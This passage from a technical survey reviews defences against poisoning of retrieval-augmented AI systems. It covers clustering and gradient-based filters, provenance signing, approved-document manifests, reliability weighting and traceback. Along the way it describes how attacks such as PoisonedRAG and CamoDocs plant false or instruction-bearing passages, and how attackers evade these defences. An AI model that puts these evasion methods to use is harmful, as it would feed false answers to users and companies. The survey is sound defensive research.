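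Thorough checks take time, so a company has to decide whether new documents should be searchable in the meantime. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, tested a compromise in which new documents are searchable at once but are hidden if the check hasn't approved them by a deadline. When the checking system had a backlog, the deadline cut the median number of times a search returned a poisoned document from 34 to 7. Keeping documents hidden until they passed prevented this exposure, but clean documents then took 6.3 seconds to appear instead of about 3 milliseconds. That delay might matter to a news service, but a staff handbook can wait six seconds, or until the next morning if a person needs to review the page. Under either approach, a poisoned document that passes the check stays in the search results.

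## Can poisoned passages be recognised among the search results?

Checking the search results for poisoned passages works well when an attacker has planted several similar texts for one question, but poorly when there is only one text or the attacker has made the texts look different. The check runs after the search and before the system builds the prompt. Because it examines only the five to twenty passages found for that question, it can catch a small group of poisoned texts that a scan of the whole index would overlook. But it adds processing to every question and sometimes discards genuine passages.

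### Why planted passages look alike

An attacker who plants several texts wants each to match the same question and give the same false answer, and often generates them all with one language model and one prompt. Genuine passages on a subject usually come from different authors with different purposes, so they have less in common.

Suppose an employee asks how much parental leave they get. The search returns the handbook's entry (A), a page on how to apply for leave (B) and three planted wiki pages (P1, P2 and P3), each of which says in slightly different words that leave is now two weeks. Their cosine similarities might be:

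| | B | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| B | | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| P1 | | | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| P2 | | | | 0.94 |

The planted pages have an average similarity of 0.93 to one another, and no other pair scores above 0.66. Any cutoff between 0.66 and 0.91 puts the planted pages in one group and leaves A and B on their own.

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this clustering assumption on 900 cases, covering three attacks on 100 questions from each of three collections. In 896 cases, the planted passages were on average closer to one another than to the genuine ones. In 862, a clustering program put all the planted passages in one cluster. But each attack uses one procedure to produce all its texts for a question, so the 900 cases cover only three ways of writing planted text.

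The pattern was weakest on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages. When the attacker could see the embedding model, all the planted passages fell into one cluster for only 82% of the MS MARCO questions. The planted passages were also closer to the genuine passages (an average distance of 0.63) than the genuine passages were to one another (0.68), so a loose cutoff would group genuine passages with the planted ones.

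### Removing the tightest group

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses k-means clustering to split the retrieved passages into two groups. The algorithm picks two centres, assigns each passage to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. This always produces two groups, even if every passage is genuine, so TrustRAG also uses ROUGE-L to measure word overlap within a group. Planted passages tend to share long sequences of words, so TrustRAG removes a tight group if its overlap is high and keeps it if the overlap is low.

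In a second stage, the language model generates information about the question without using the retrieved passages. It then groups the passages that agree, discards those that conflict or are irrelevant, and chooses whether to base its answer on the passages or on the information it generated.

Zhou and colleagues tested both stages with Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. When three of the five retrieved passages were planted, clustering alone cut the attack's success rate from 97% to 3%. When only one was planted, clustering cut it from 73% to 50%, and the second stage brought it down to 9%. Zhou and colleagues designed the first stage to leave a lone planted passage for the second stage to handle.

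The second stage depends heavily on the model's training. With all five passages planted, the system still answered 83% of the questions correctly. Llama answered 70% correctly without any documents, so most of the system's correct answers probably came from Llama's training.

GuardRAG, Jiao and colleagues' method, doesn't use a language model for its check. It works in four steps:

1. It retrieves ten passages instead of five and drops near-copies, meaning any passage with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 to a higher-ranked one.
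2. It finds each passage's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances, and sets a cutoff in the middle of the largest gap. If the cutoff is above 0.70, it forms no clusters.
3. It merges the closest passages or groups, step by step, until the average distance between any two groups exceeds the cutoff.
4. It scores every cluster of at least three passages and removes the one with the highest score. The score is higher for clusters that are large, compact and close to the question.

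For embeddings of length 1, the distance between two passages is √(2 − 2 cos). In the parental leave example, the nearest-neighbour distances are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.37 for the planted pages, 0.82 for A and 0.87 for B. The largest gap is between 0.37 and 0.82, so the cutoff is 0.60. A and B stay separate, while the three planted pages merge into a cluster, which GuardRAG removes.

Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG with six language models and five planted passages per question. Depending on the collection, PoisonedRAG's average success rate was between 0.8% and 8.0% when the attacker couldn't see the embedding model, and between 5.7% and 16.2% when the attacker could.

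Retrieving extra passages mainly helps the system answer correctly after filtering. In a HotpotQA test with three planted passages, filtering five passages cut the attack's success rate from 76% to 8%, but only 60% of answers were correct. With ten passages, the attack succeeded 3% of the time and 86% of answers were correct.

In one case from the paper, GuardRAG removed genuine passages along with the planted ones. The question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted passages named the wrong county and four genuine ones named the right county. The cutoff came out at 0.697, just under the limit, and all nine passages merged into one cluster. GuardRAG removed them, leaving only a page of apartment listings. The model still answered correctly, presumably from its training, but it couldn't answer a question about a company's leave policy that way.

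Jiao and colleagues also tried two attacks designed to break up the cluster. In the first, they wrote the five planted passages as two distinct groups, of three and two. GuardRAG cut this attack's success rate from 76% to 6% and removed 99% of the planted passages. But GuardRAG removes only one cluster per question, so it could have removed at most three of the five passages if the groups had been separate. The two groups must nearly always have ended up in one cluster, so the test shows little about how well GuardRAG works against an attacker who succeeds in separating them. In the second attack, the attacker used feedback from GuardRAG to choose the least concentrated passages. GuardRAG then removed only 72% of them, and the attack succeeded for 23% of questions.

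### Searching with the passages themselves

*BiRD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same crowding in the order of the search results. It retrieves 20 passages for the question, then uses each one as a new query and compares the new ranking with the original. A planted passage lies close to both the question and the other planted passages, so searching with it brings up many of the same texts in a similar order. By contrast, searching with the handbook's genuine entry on parental leave would also bring up entries on sick pay and holidays, which rank lower for the question.

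BiRD measures the agreement between two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 (sum of d²) / (n (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of passages that appear in both rankings, and d is the difference between a passage's two positions. The result runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The passage's final score is

score = similarity to the question / (1 − ρ)

and BiRD removes passages that score above 2.5. Suppose a planted passage has a similarity of 0.8 to the question, and its ranking contains the same five passages with two neighbours swapped. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ is 0.9 and the score is 8. A genuine passage with the same similarity but a ρ of 0.2 scores 1 and stays.

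Gao and colleagues tested BiRD with three embedding models, three language models and five planted passages per question. Its best result against PoisonedRAG was on Natural Questions, where it cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 6% with one combination of models. Its worst was on HotpotQA, where it cut the rate only from 90% to 51% with another combination.

BiRD did almost nothing against passages containing an instruction to the model. On Natural Questions, these attacks succeeded about 25% of the time both with and without it, averaged over the nine combinations. On MS MARCO, with the language model used to compare BiRD with three other defences, the attack succeeded 26% of the time with each embedding model when there was no defence, and 22% to 27% of the time with BiRD. Gao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a threshold chosen using PoisonedRAG also works for prompt injection,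 because BiRD did better than the other three defences. It did better largely because those defences made the attack succeed more often. Gao and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about BiRD.

### Words that raise the similarity score

GMTP and ProGRank examine each passage separately, so they could in principle catch a lone planted text. They look for signs that an attacker used software to optimise the text's embedding. This optimisation often leaves gibberish in the text. For example, one planted text includes "sweaters none cheerleading" before a false statement about school uniforms.

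*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter called gradient-based masked token probability (GMTP). For each token (a word or part of a word), GMTP calculates a gradient, which measures how much the passage's similarity to the question would change if the token's representation changed slightly. It takes up to ten tokens with the largest gradients, hides them one at a time, and has BERT, a small language model, estimate the probability of the original token from the surrounding text. It then averages the five lowest probabilities and removes the passage if the result is less than a tenth of the average for genuine passages.

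In ordinary text, context makes even important words fairly predictable. Their average probabilities were 14% to 34% in relevant genuine passages, compared with less than 0.6% in planted ones. Kim and colleagues tested GMTP on 200 questions from each of three collections, with two embedding models. It cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 70–90% to 3.5–9.5%. It also cut the success rates of two other attacks, whose planted texts targeted any question containing the word "iPhone", to 2% or less.

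GMTP works less well when the attacker optimises fewer tokens. It caught nearly all the planted texts that had 30 optimised tokens, but only 50% to 70% of those that had one. Texts with one optimised token reached the top ten less often, but on Natural Questions 282 out of 1,000 still did.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GMTP may miss naturally written falsehoods, which they did not test. They argue that an attacker can't be sure the search will retrieve such a passage, but Sung and colleagues showed in tests that copying the question into the passage makes retrieval very likely. GMTP might also remove useful passages full of surnames or part numbers, which BERT can't easily predict, so a company should set the threshold using its own documents.

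*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) tests how stable a passage's match with the question is. In each of 20 runs, it makes small random changes, such as hiding some of the passage's words or switching off parts of the embedding model. It then calculates a gradient, which measures how the similarity between passage and question would respond to changes in a small set of the model's weights. If the match depends on a few words, this gradient should change sharply whenever one of them is missing.

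One of ProGRank's two measures is the consistency of the gradients:

consistency = length of the average gradient / √(average squared length)

If two runs both give the gradient (1, 0), the consistency is 1. If they give (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5) and the consistency is 0.71. Opposite gradients give 0. The second measure depends on how far the least stable runs are from the average. ProGRank turns both measures into penalties, subtracts them from the similarity score and reorders the passages.

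Without a defence, the three attacks succeeded, as judged by a language model, for 65% to 96% of questions, depending on the attack and the collection. ProGRank cut all these rates to zero. When Yin and colleagues adapted the attacks to evade ProGRank, the average success rates were 1.6% to 3.4%.

These results come from a much easier search than a real one, because the search for each question covered only 50 genuine passages. The penalties could do more harm in a large store, where an unstable but relevant passage could fall below many irrelevant ones. The second penalty can approach 6, and ProGRank typically applies about half of it, while two cosine similarities can differ by at most 2. The paper also contains at least one arithmetical error. It gives the average success rate of the three attacks on MS MARCO as 3.3%, but the individual rates, measured by matching the text of the answers,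 were 0%, 1.1% and 0%.

Both methods need gradients from an embedding model, which a company can't get if it uses a commercial model through an outside service. In that case, ProGRank can use gradients from a substitute model.

### When the genuine passages are the ones that agree

A tight group of passages may be genuine. Three departments might each have a page stating the correct parental leave policy, and those pages could be about as similar to each other as the planted pages in the example. Jiao and colleagues tested this without an attack by adding copies or paraphrases of correct passages. With only the original passages, 90% of GuardRAG's answers were correct. Adding near-identical copies made no difference, because GuardRAG removes them before clustering. When paraphrases were added, it removed an average of 3.6 passages per question as a suspicious cluster, and only 72% of its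 answers were correct.

If one false page appears alongside three correct paraphrases, GuardRAG may remove the correct pages and keep the false one. It never removes a cluster of fewer than three passages, so it can't single out an attack that plants only one text, such as CorruptRAG.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite assumption. It treats agreement among most of the passages as a sign that those passages are genuine, and looks for planted passages among the outliers. An encoder, a separate language or embedding model, processes the question alone and then with each passage. RAGSentinel records how each passage shifts the encoder's internal state, then subtracts the average shift to remove what the passages have in common, such as their topic.

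RAGSentinel then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the shifts. Like the ordinary median used to detect hubs, it is little affected by a few extreme values. RAGSentinel ranks the passages by how far their shifts point away from this median and from their nearest neighbours, and keeps at most half of them (rounded up).

In the parental leave example, three of the five passages are planted. GuardRAG removes them, but RAGSentinel would probably treat them as the consensus and keep them. If there were one false page and four correct paraphrases, RAGSentinel would work better. Similarity alone can't distinguish a group of planted passages from a group of correct ones.

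### What RAGSentinel certifies

Quan and colleagues prove that RAGSentinel keeps exactly half the passages (rounded up), all of them genuine, if certain conditions hold. Planted passages must make up less than half of the retrieved set, and their shifts must point in a sufficiently different direction from every genuine passage's. The gap between the scores of planted and genuine passages must also be larger than a set margin. Finally, the genuine passages must be close enough together. If p of the k retrieved passages are planted,

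‖μ‖ > Δ × k / (k − 2p)

where μ is the average shift of the genuine passages after RAGSentinel has subtracted the overall average, and Δ is the greatest distance between the shifts of any two genuine passages.

This last condition is stricter than it looks. Subtracting the average makes the shifts add up to zero, so with one planted passage among ten, the nine genuine shifts must cancel out the planted one. This makes μ only a ninth as long as the planted shift. The factor k / (k − 2p) is 10/8, or 1.25, so the planted shift must be more than 9 × 1.25, or about 11, times as long as the greatest distance between any two genuine shifts. The encoder would have to represent the genuine passages almost identically, which is unlikely when they come from a handbook, a wiki and a customer ticket.

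A company also can't check whether the proof's conditions hold for a particular question, because it would need to know which passages are planted. The method is certain to work when they hold, but the proof can't be used to certify any individual answer.

In experiments, RAGSentinel worked much better than these strict conditions would suggest. With two planted passages among ten, PoisonedRAG's success rate stayed below 14%. But with four or more, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one. With five, the number PoisonedRAG normally plants, only 31% of answers on Natural Questions were correct.

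Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method but couldn't query the encoder. One of these attacks raised the success rate on HotpotQA from 8% to 11%. The researchers leave open what an attacker with access to the encoder could do. The default encoder is a public model, so an attacker who guessed which encoder a company used could download it.

### The cost when nobody is attacking

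Most questions in a company are not under attack, so a small loss on ordinary questions can outweigh a large gain on poisoned ones. The table shows results for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. The BiRD figures are averages over nine combinations of embedding model and language model.

| Method | Planted passages | Attack success, before and after | Correct answers without an attack, before and after |
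|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | 1 among 5 | 73%, 9% | 71%, 82% |
| GuardRAG | 5 among 10 | 80%, 2% | Not reported |
| BiRD | 5 among 20 | 88%, 17% | 80%, 68% |
| GMTP | Up to 5 among 10 | 80%, 3.5% | 59.5%, 56.5% |
| ProGRank | 5 added to 50 | 65%, 0% | 17.5%, 22.5% (exact wording) |
| RAGSentinel | 1 among 10 | 38%, 3% | 78%, 71% |

The table can't be used to rank the methods, because the tests used different language models, numbers of planted passages and ways of judging answers. The effect on scores also varies between collections. RAGSentinel lost 15 percentage points on HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 8B, but nothing on MS MARCO with Mistral 7B. GMTP lost 11.5 points on MS MARCO with one embedding model and 2 with another. ProGRank improved the score on Natural Questions, but on HotpotQA it cut F1, which here measures word overlap with the right answer, from 0.44 to 0.30.

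TrustRAG's results vary the most. It improved accuracy in Zhou and colleagues' own test, and Quan and colleagues found a small improvement on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. But when Kim and colleagues tested it with the older Llama 2 7B, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 59.5% to 36%.

A likely explanation is that TrustRAG works best when the language model can already answer the question without the retrieved passages. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with NeoQA, a set of questions about invented events and facts that can't have been in a model's training data. Without any attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved passages, and accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. Private company documents resemble NeoQA more than Wikipedia because they are unlikely to be in a model's training data. A company considering any of these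 checks should test it on questions that its language model can't answer without the documents.

### Planted texts that don't resemble one another

Jung and colleagues also built an attack, CamoDocs, designed to avoid the patterns many defences rely on. The planted documents mix false statements with harmless material on the same subject, don't copy the question, and have embeddings that are more spread out. The attacker doesn't need access to the system's embedding model or language model.

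The researchers tested the CamoDocs attack, planting ten documents per question, against seven defences, including TrustRAG, a keyword-based voting method, a reranker and a simple filter for passages that copy the question. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded in an average of 61.8% of cases with GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The simple filter kept the success rates of three older attacks below 12%, but it had little to detect in CamoDocs because the planted documents didn't contain the question.

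TrustRAG resisted CamoDocs better than the other six defences, but the NeoQA result shows how much useful material it can remove. Jung and colleagues did not test GuardRAG, BiRD, GMTP, ProGRank or RAGSentinel. GuardRAG and BiRD would probably do worse against CamoDocs than against PoisonedRAG, since both depend on planted passages lying close together. RAGSentinel's guarantee wouldn't apply if half or more of the retrieved passages were planted, which is quite possible with ten planted documents per question. GMTP and ProGRank don't need planted passages to cluster, but CamoDocs also limits how unnatural its wording becomes, so only a direct test would show whether they can detect it. A system that also weights passages by their source has some evidence that doesn't depend on the attacker's wording.

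## What does provenance metadata prove, and does it make answers safer?

Provenance metadata can prove that a chunk hasn't changed since a trusted program signed it, but not that the chunk was true. It makes answers safer if the system acts on it. The best results so far come from a simple rule that excludes chunks from documents not on an approved list. Labeling each passage with how far the model should trust it also helps, but nearly half of the attacks still succeeded in the one available test. After an attack, investigators can use the metadata to trace a bad answer to the account that uploaded the document.

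### What a record contains

The loader creates the record when a document enters the store. For the handbook's chunk on parental leave, it might look like this:

| Field | Example | What someone can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Staff handbook, page 12, personnel file server | Whether that page contains this text |
| Author | Personnel department's account | Whether the server's logs show that account uploading the file |
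| Ingestion time | 3 March 2026, 09:14 | Whether the time fits the logs |
| Document version | 2026 edition, revision 7 | Whether a newer revision exists |
| Content hash | SHA-256 fingerprint of the chunk | Whether the text has changed |
| Embedding model | text-embedding-3-large | Whether that model gives the stored embedding |
| Permission label | All staff | Whether it matches the file server's access list |
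| Trust level | Official policy | Only who assigned it |
| Signature | Made with the ingestion service's key | Whether any signed field has changed |

The content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, is one of the strongest checks. With the standard SHA-256 method, changing "sixteen weeks" to "two weeks" produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same fingerprint. But an intruder who can edit the store can replace both the text and its hash, so the record also needs a signature. The ingestion service signs the fields with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the fields haven't changed since.

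A signed metadata field can still be false. If the loader copies the author's name from a PDF's properties, which anyone can edit, the signature proves only that the loader recorded that name. The name of the account that uploaded the file is better evidence, although someone may have stolen the password. A signed permission label can also be wrong, and a trust level is always somebody's judgement.

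### How chunking and summarising lose the record

A hash of the whole handbook won't match any single chunk of it, so the chunker has to copy the handbook's record to every chunk and add the chunk's own hash and position in the file. A chunker that passes on only text loses the record. Chunking can also separate a rule from information about whether it still applies. If page 1 states that a newer edition has replaced the handbook, the chunk from page 12 won't include that warning unless its record includes the version.

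Summaries are harder to handle because they mix sources. Suppose a system writes one description of parental leave from the handbook, which grants sixteen weeks, and a planted wiki page, which lists two. The description has no single author or trust level. The system could list both sources and give the summary the lower trust level, but then one careless wiki comment would downgrade every summary that drew on it. It could instead write separate summaries for official and unofficial sources, but this takes more computation and leaves out some connections. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list RAG that preserves provenance among the problems that researchers haven't yet specified properly.

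### How VectorPin signs an embedding

In Wanger's tests, statistical detectors missed small changes to stored embeddings. Wanger therefore designed VectorPin, an open-source protocol that signs each embedding together with its source text. It works in five steps:

1. The ingestion service converts the chunk's text to a standard Unicode form, so that two ways of encoding "é" count as the same letter, and computes its SHA-256 hash.
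2. It writes the embedding's numbers as bytes in a fixed format and hashes those too.
3. It puts both hashes in a record with the embedding model's name, the number of dimensions and the time.
4. It writes the record in one standard form, with the fields in sorted order and no spaces, and signs it with Ed25519, a widely used signature method.
5. A program that later reads the chunk checks the signature with the public key, hashes the text and the embedding again, and compares the results and the model's name with the record.

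If an intruder changes "sixteen" to "two" in the handbook's chunk but leaves its embedding alone, the chunk still comes up for questions about leave. The text's hash no longer matches, however, so the verifier reports a source mismatch. If the intruder alters the embedding, even by an amount too small for a statistical detector, the verifier reports a tampered vector. If the record lists a different embedding model from the one the company expects, the verifier reports a model mismatch. Separate results help the company choose the right response, because a tampered vector suggests an attack, while a source mismatch may only mean that somebody edited the handbook and the index hasn't been updated.

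The verifier always checks the signature, but it compares the text and the embedding only if the calling program supplies them. Wanger suggests checking the signature alone during searches and doing the full comparison in audits. That is faster, but an altered chunk with its original record would pass the signature check and remain in use until the audit. To keep altered chunks out of answers, the company has to hash at least the text of each retrieved chunk before adding it to the prompt, which is quick for five or ten chunks. The embedding check needs the exact numbers that the service signed, so a store that keeps only heavily compressed embeddings would fail this check even without an attack.

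Wanger argues from VectorPin's design that it detects every kind of alteration the paper considers. The claim follows from the hashes and doesn't need an experiment, but it covers only changes made after signing. If a contributor uploads a false leave policy through the normal route, the service signs it and every later check succeeds. The same happens if someone edits the handbook before the service embeds it. An attacker who steals the private key can sign anything. To cover the steps before signing, Wanger recommends combining VectorPin with existing tools such as in-toto, which signs each step of a software pipeline, and C2PA, which signs the history of documents and media.

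An intruder can also misuse genuine records. VectorPin doesn't automatically tie a chunk to its place in the store, so a chunk copied into another customer's collection with its embedding and record would still pass verification. The protocol reserves optional fields for the collection, record and customer, which can prevent this if the verifier checks them. An intruder could also restore last year's leave policy with its valid signature, or delete the current one, which leaves nothing to verify. Checking the store against a signed list of what it should currently contain would reveal both changes.

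VectorPin has no standard fields for the author, permission label or trust level. A company can add them as extra fields, which the signature then covers. If the permission label isn't covered, an intruder could change the label on a salary review to "all staff" and the signature would still be valid.

### Admitting only approved documents

A list of approved documents can keep out a false document that arrives through the normal route, which a signature can't do. The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested such a list, or manifest, on a system that answered questions about the British government's guidance on building regulations, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The system ran on LightRAG, an open-source program that searches text chunks and a knowledge graph. A language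 model builds the graph from the documents and writes a short description of each item and relationship in it.

The store held two official volumes, split into 850 chunks, and the manifest recorded each file's name, source and hash. The main defence test used 150 questions. For each of 72 questions, the attacker added five documents written to distort the knowledge graph, and the system answered each of these poisoned questions three times. The filter raised the scores of chunks from approved documents and lowered the scores of chunks it couldn't trace to the manifest, which pushed the planted chunks below the cutoff. The thesis also tested an answer check, in which a second model withholds an answer unless the cited evidence supports it.

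| Defence | Attacker's value, poisoned questions | Refused, poisoned questions | Correct, poisoned questions | Correct, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Manifest filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Both | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

The manifest filter more than doubled the share of correct answers to poisoned questions. Combining it with the answer check brought the attack's success rate to zero, mostly because the system refused to answer. He therefore recommends that researchers always report how many questions a defence refuses alongside the attack's success rate. A third defence, which compared the graph with a table of 145 official values, had no measurable effect, partly because the planted documents often claimed that a different rule applied rather than contradicting a number in the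 table.

The filter didn't judge what the documents claimed, so rewording them didn't help the attacker. When all three defences were on, no planted chunks reached the model, even in a version of the attack that rewrote them to seem more relevant and less unusual. The filter also didn't change the order of the genuine chunks, because they all came from approved documents and got the same bonus. However, it also tested for chunks that ranked high in one kind of search but not in others. One version of that test reduced accuracy by 32 percentage points when there was no attack, so the manifest is the part worth copying.

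Even with the manifest filter, five of the 216 answers to poisoned questions gave the attacker's value, and none of the five cited a planted chunk. For two questions where planted text had got past the filter this way, He recorded the whole prompt three times each. In all six prompts, the false claim appeared in the graph's descriptions but not in the chunks. LightRAG had already generated those descriptions from the planted documents. The descriptions carry no record of their sources, and the filter checked only chunks.

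Another test used a genuine 2026 amendment to the fire safety guidance and 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment in the store, 17 with it in the store but not in the manifest, and 16 with it in both. The filter does not appear to have reduced the number of correct answers, even though it removed all the amendment's chunks when the manifest didn't list it, just as it removed planted ones. The amendment's content could be recognised by its wording for 16 questions, and for at least 14 of those it reached the model through the graph's descriptions. In a RAG system without a graph, the filter would probably have lost most of those answers.

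A company should therefore apply the manifest before indexing, so that an unapproved document can't contribute to the graph either, and should approve genuine amendments quickly. This is practical for a handbook that two people edit, much harder for a wiki with hundreds of edits a day, and impossible for customer tickets unless somebody reads each one first. The thesis reports tests of only one system with two official volumes, so it doesn't show how well a manifest works when approval takes time or the person approving makes mistakes.

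### Whether models heed source labels

A company that can't restrict contributions to approved documents can label each passage and let the model take the labels into account. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) tested this against an attack on a system that answers from a knowledge graph. The researchers added a sentence to each stored paragraph, rating its trustworthiness 5 out of 5 for clean text and 3 out of 5 for questionable text. The attack's success rate fell from 89.2% to 45.7% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Rewording the user's question reduced it by 1.5 percentage points, and letting the model use more of its own knowledge reduced it by 2.1.

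The labels evidently had some effect on the model, but the test favoured the defence because the researchers assigned the ratings themselves and knew which paragraphs were planted. A real system has to estimate trust and will sometimes get it wrong. Even with accurate labels, nearly half of the attacks succeeded. The test also doesn't show at which stage the labels helped, since a language model processed them both while building the graph and while answering.

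Models are also influenced by claims in a document about itself. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, removing the claim that the planted text was more recent than the facts it contradicted lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 18.3 percentage points, more than removing any other persuasive feature tested. In another test, a researcher planted fake notices of a 2026 amendment to three building rules. All 18 answers repeated the false value and the claim that it had replaced the old one. Some gave the correct stair width of 800 mm as the earlier requirement and 900 mm as the current one. The scoring program counted many of these answers as correct because they contained the right number.

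A label therefore needs to come from the system and appear outside the passage, in a part of the prompt that contributors can't write to. Otherwise an attacker could include a sentence rating the planted text 5 out of 5. A version field would also let the system check a claimed amendment against the official list before the model reads it, and would help even without an attacker. In a small test of the building-regulations system, He asked two questions about which official document a value came from, and the system didn't name the right one for either. He links this to the lack of edition details in the chunks and descriptions.

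### Giving reliable sources more votes

A model can ignore a label, but a system can also enforce trust by giving more weight to some sources when passages disagree. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, propose a method called RA-RAG that works out the weights by comparing sources with one another. It groups documents by source and asks the language model a set of test questions, using one source at a time. At first every source has an equal vote on each answer. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winning answer, leaving out the questions it couldn't answer. RA-RAG turns this into a new weight, where N is the number of sources:

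weight = N × reliability − 1

It then repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle.

In one example, a user asks when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* starts. Of six sources, three have no answer, two give November 2018 and one gives the correct date, November 2017. A majority vote would choose 2018. RA-RAG chooses 2017 because it weights sources by their estimated reliability. The two sources that give 2018 have reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, and their weights of 0.56 and 0.92 add up to 1.48. The source that gives 2017 has a reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34.

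Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG mainly on simulated sources. In one experiment with nine sources, each was correct either 90% or 10% of the time. Simple voting was much less accurate once more than four were unreliable, while RA-RAG held up well. To save time, RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source and stops after finding four sources with relevant information. With 1,000 sources, this cut the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

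The researchers also estimated the reliability of three real sources, using Google News to check their claims.

| Source | Claims checked | Estimated reliability | Actual share of true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 |
| A breaking-news account on X | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 |

These estimates are fairly close, but the claims were public and widely reported. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics with few other sources. A company's leave policy may appear only in its handbook, so there is nothing to compare it with. The company can more simply rank the handbook above the wiki.

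Attackers can also exploit estimated reliability. False sources that agree with one another and outnumber the honest ones could win the first vote, and later rounds would then raise their weights further. An attacker with access to a usually accurate wiki could use its reputation to support one false page. Hwang and colleagues mention a similar risk, that someone hacks a reliable account and publishes false information before the system updates its estimates. Recording each page's author would limit the damage, since a new contributor wouldn't inherit the whole wiki's score.

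*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) combines a given ranking of sources by trust with a test for contradictions. The language model answers the question once for each retrieved passage, using only that passage. A smaller model then compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other. ReliabilityRAG keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, and if two sets are the same size, it keeps the more trusted one. Suppose the handbook and a personnel notice both give sixteen weeks of leave, while two wiki pages give two weeks. Each pair is consistent, so ReliabilityRAG keeps the pair that includes the handbook, the top-ranked source.

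Shen and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions with ten passages, replacing one with an instruction to give a false answer. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model and method | No attack | Top-ranked passage replaced | Tenth passage replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary RAG | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary RAG | 58.4% | 37.4% | 9.6% |
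| Llama 3.2 3B, ReliabilityRAG | 60.2% | 57.0% | 59.0% |

ReliabilityRAG prevented most of the damage and barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack, although it needs a model call for each passage and another for the final answer. But with one planted passage among ten, the genuine passages usually outnumber it, and the order of trust matters only in a tie. The table therefore mainly shows the benefit of checking for contradictions.

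A second version, for larger sets of passages, depends much more on their order. It draws two passages at a time from 50, over 20 rounds, and each passage is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked just above it. The top passage is drawn about four times on average, while the fiftieth has about a 2% chance of ever being drawn. An attack on the fiftieth passage left GPT-4o-mini's accuracy unchanged at 68.6%, mainly because the model hardly ever read that passage. In another test, this version still performed fairly well when the attacker controlled the lowest-ranked 40% of the passages, but together those get less than 4% of the draws with the default settings.

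All of these tests used search rank to measure trust. That is reasonable on the web because search companies have spent decades learning to demote unreliable sites. In a company's vector store, rank measures similarity to the question, and an attacker can often get a planted page to the top by copying the question's words. The company would need to order passages by the source or trust level in a signed record instead. The method accepts any order, but Shen and colleagues haven't tested one based on provenance.

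They also prove that, under two conditions, the chance of keeping any planted passage shrinks towards zero as the number of passages grows. Planted passages must make up no more than a fifth of the total, and the contradiction model must rarely make mistakes. With ten passages, two of them planted, the model must wrongly find a contradiction between two genuine answers less than 6.25% of the time. With 50 passages, ten of them planted, the limit falls to 1.25%. The proof therefore requires a more accurate model for larger sets, which are also where it offers the most protection. The model that Shen and colleagues chose has an error rate of about 9% on a standard test. That figure includes other kinds of mistake, but it is high enough to doubt that the conditions hold in practice.

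### Tracing a bad answer to its document

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a method for finding false documents that have got past other defenses. It starts when a user reports a wrong answer. RAGForensics repeats the search for the user's question and asks a language model whether each retrieved text leads to the reported answer. It removes the texts that do and searches again until it has enough harmless texts to fill the top k. One search may not be enough because an attacker may have planted more copies than fit in the first set of results.

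Zhang and colleagues report that RAGForensics worked against three attacks on three collections, and against two attacks designed to evade it. It needs access to the store's texts but not to the internals of the embedding model or the language model, so it suits a company that uses commercial models. It also tries to recognise wrong answers that come from the model's training rather than from a planted text. A person should still confirm each report before the system deletes anything, because an attacker could report the correct answer of sixteen weeks as an error, and the system could then delete the handbook page that supports it.

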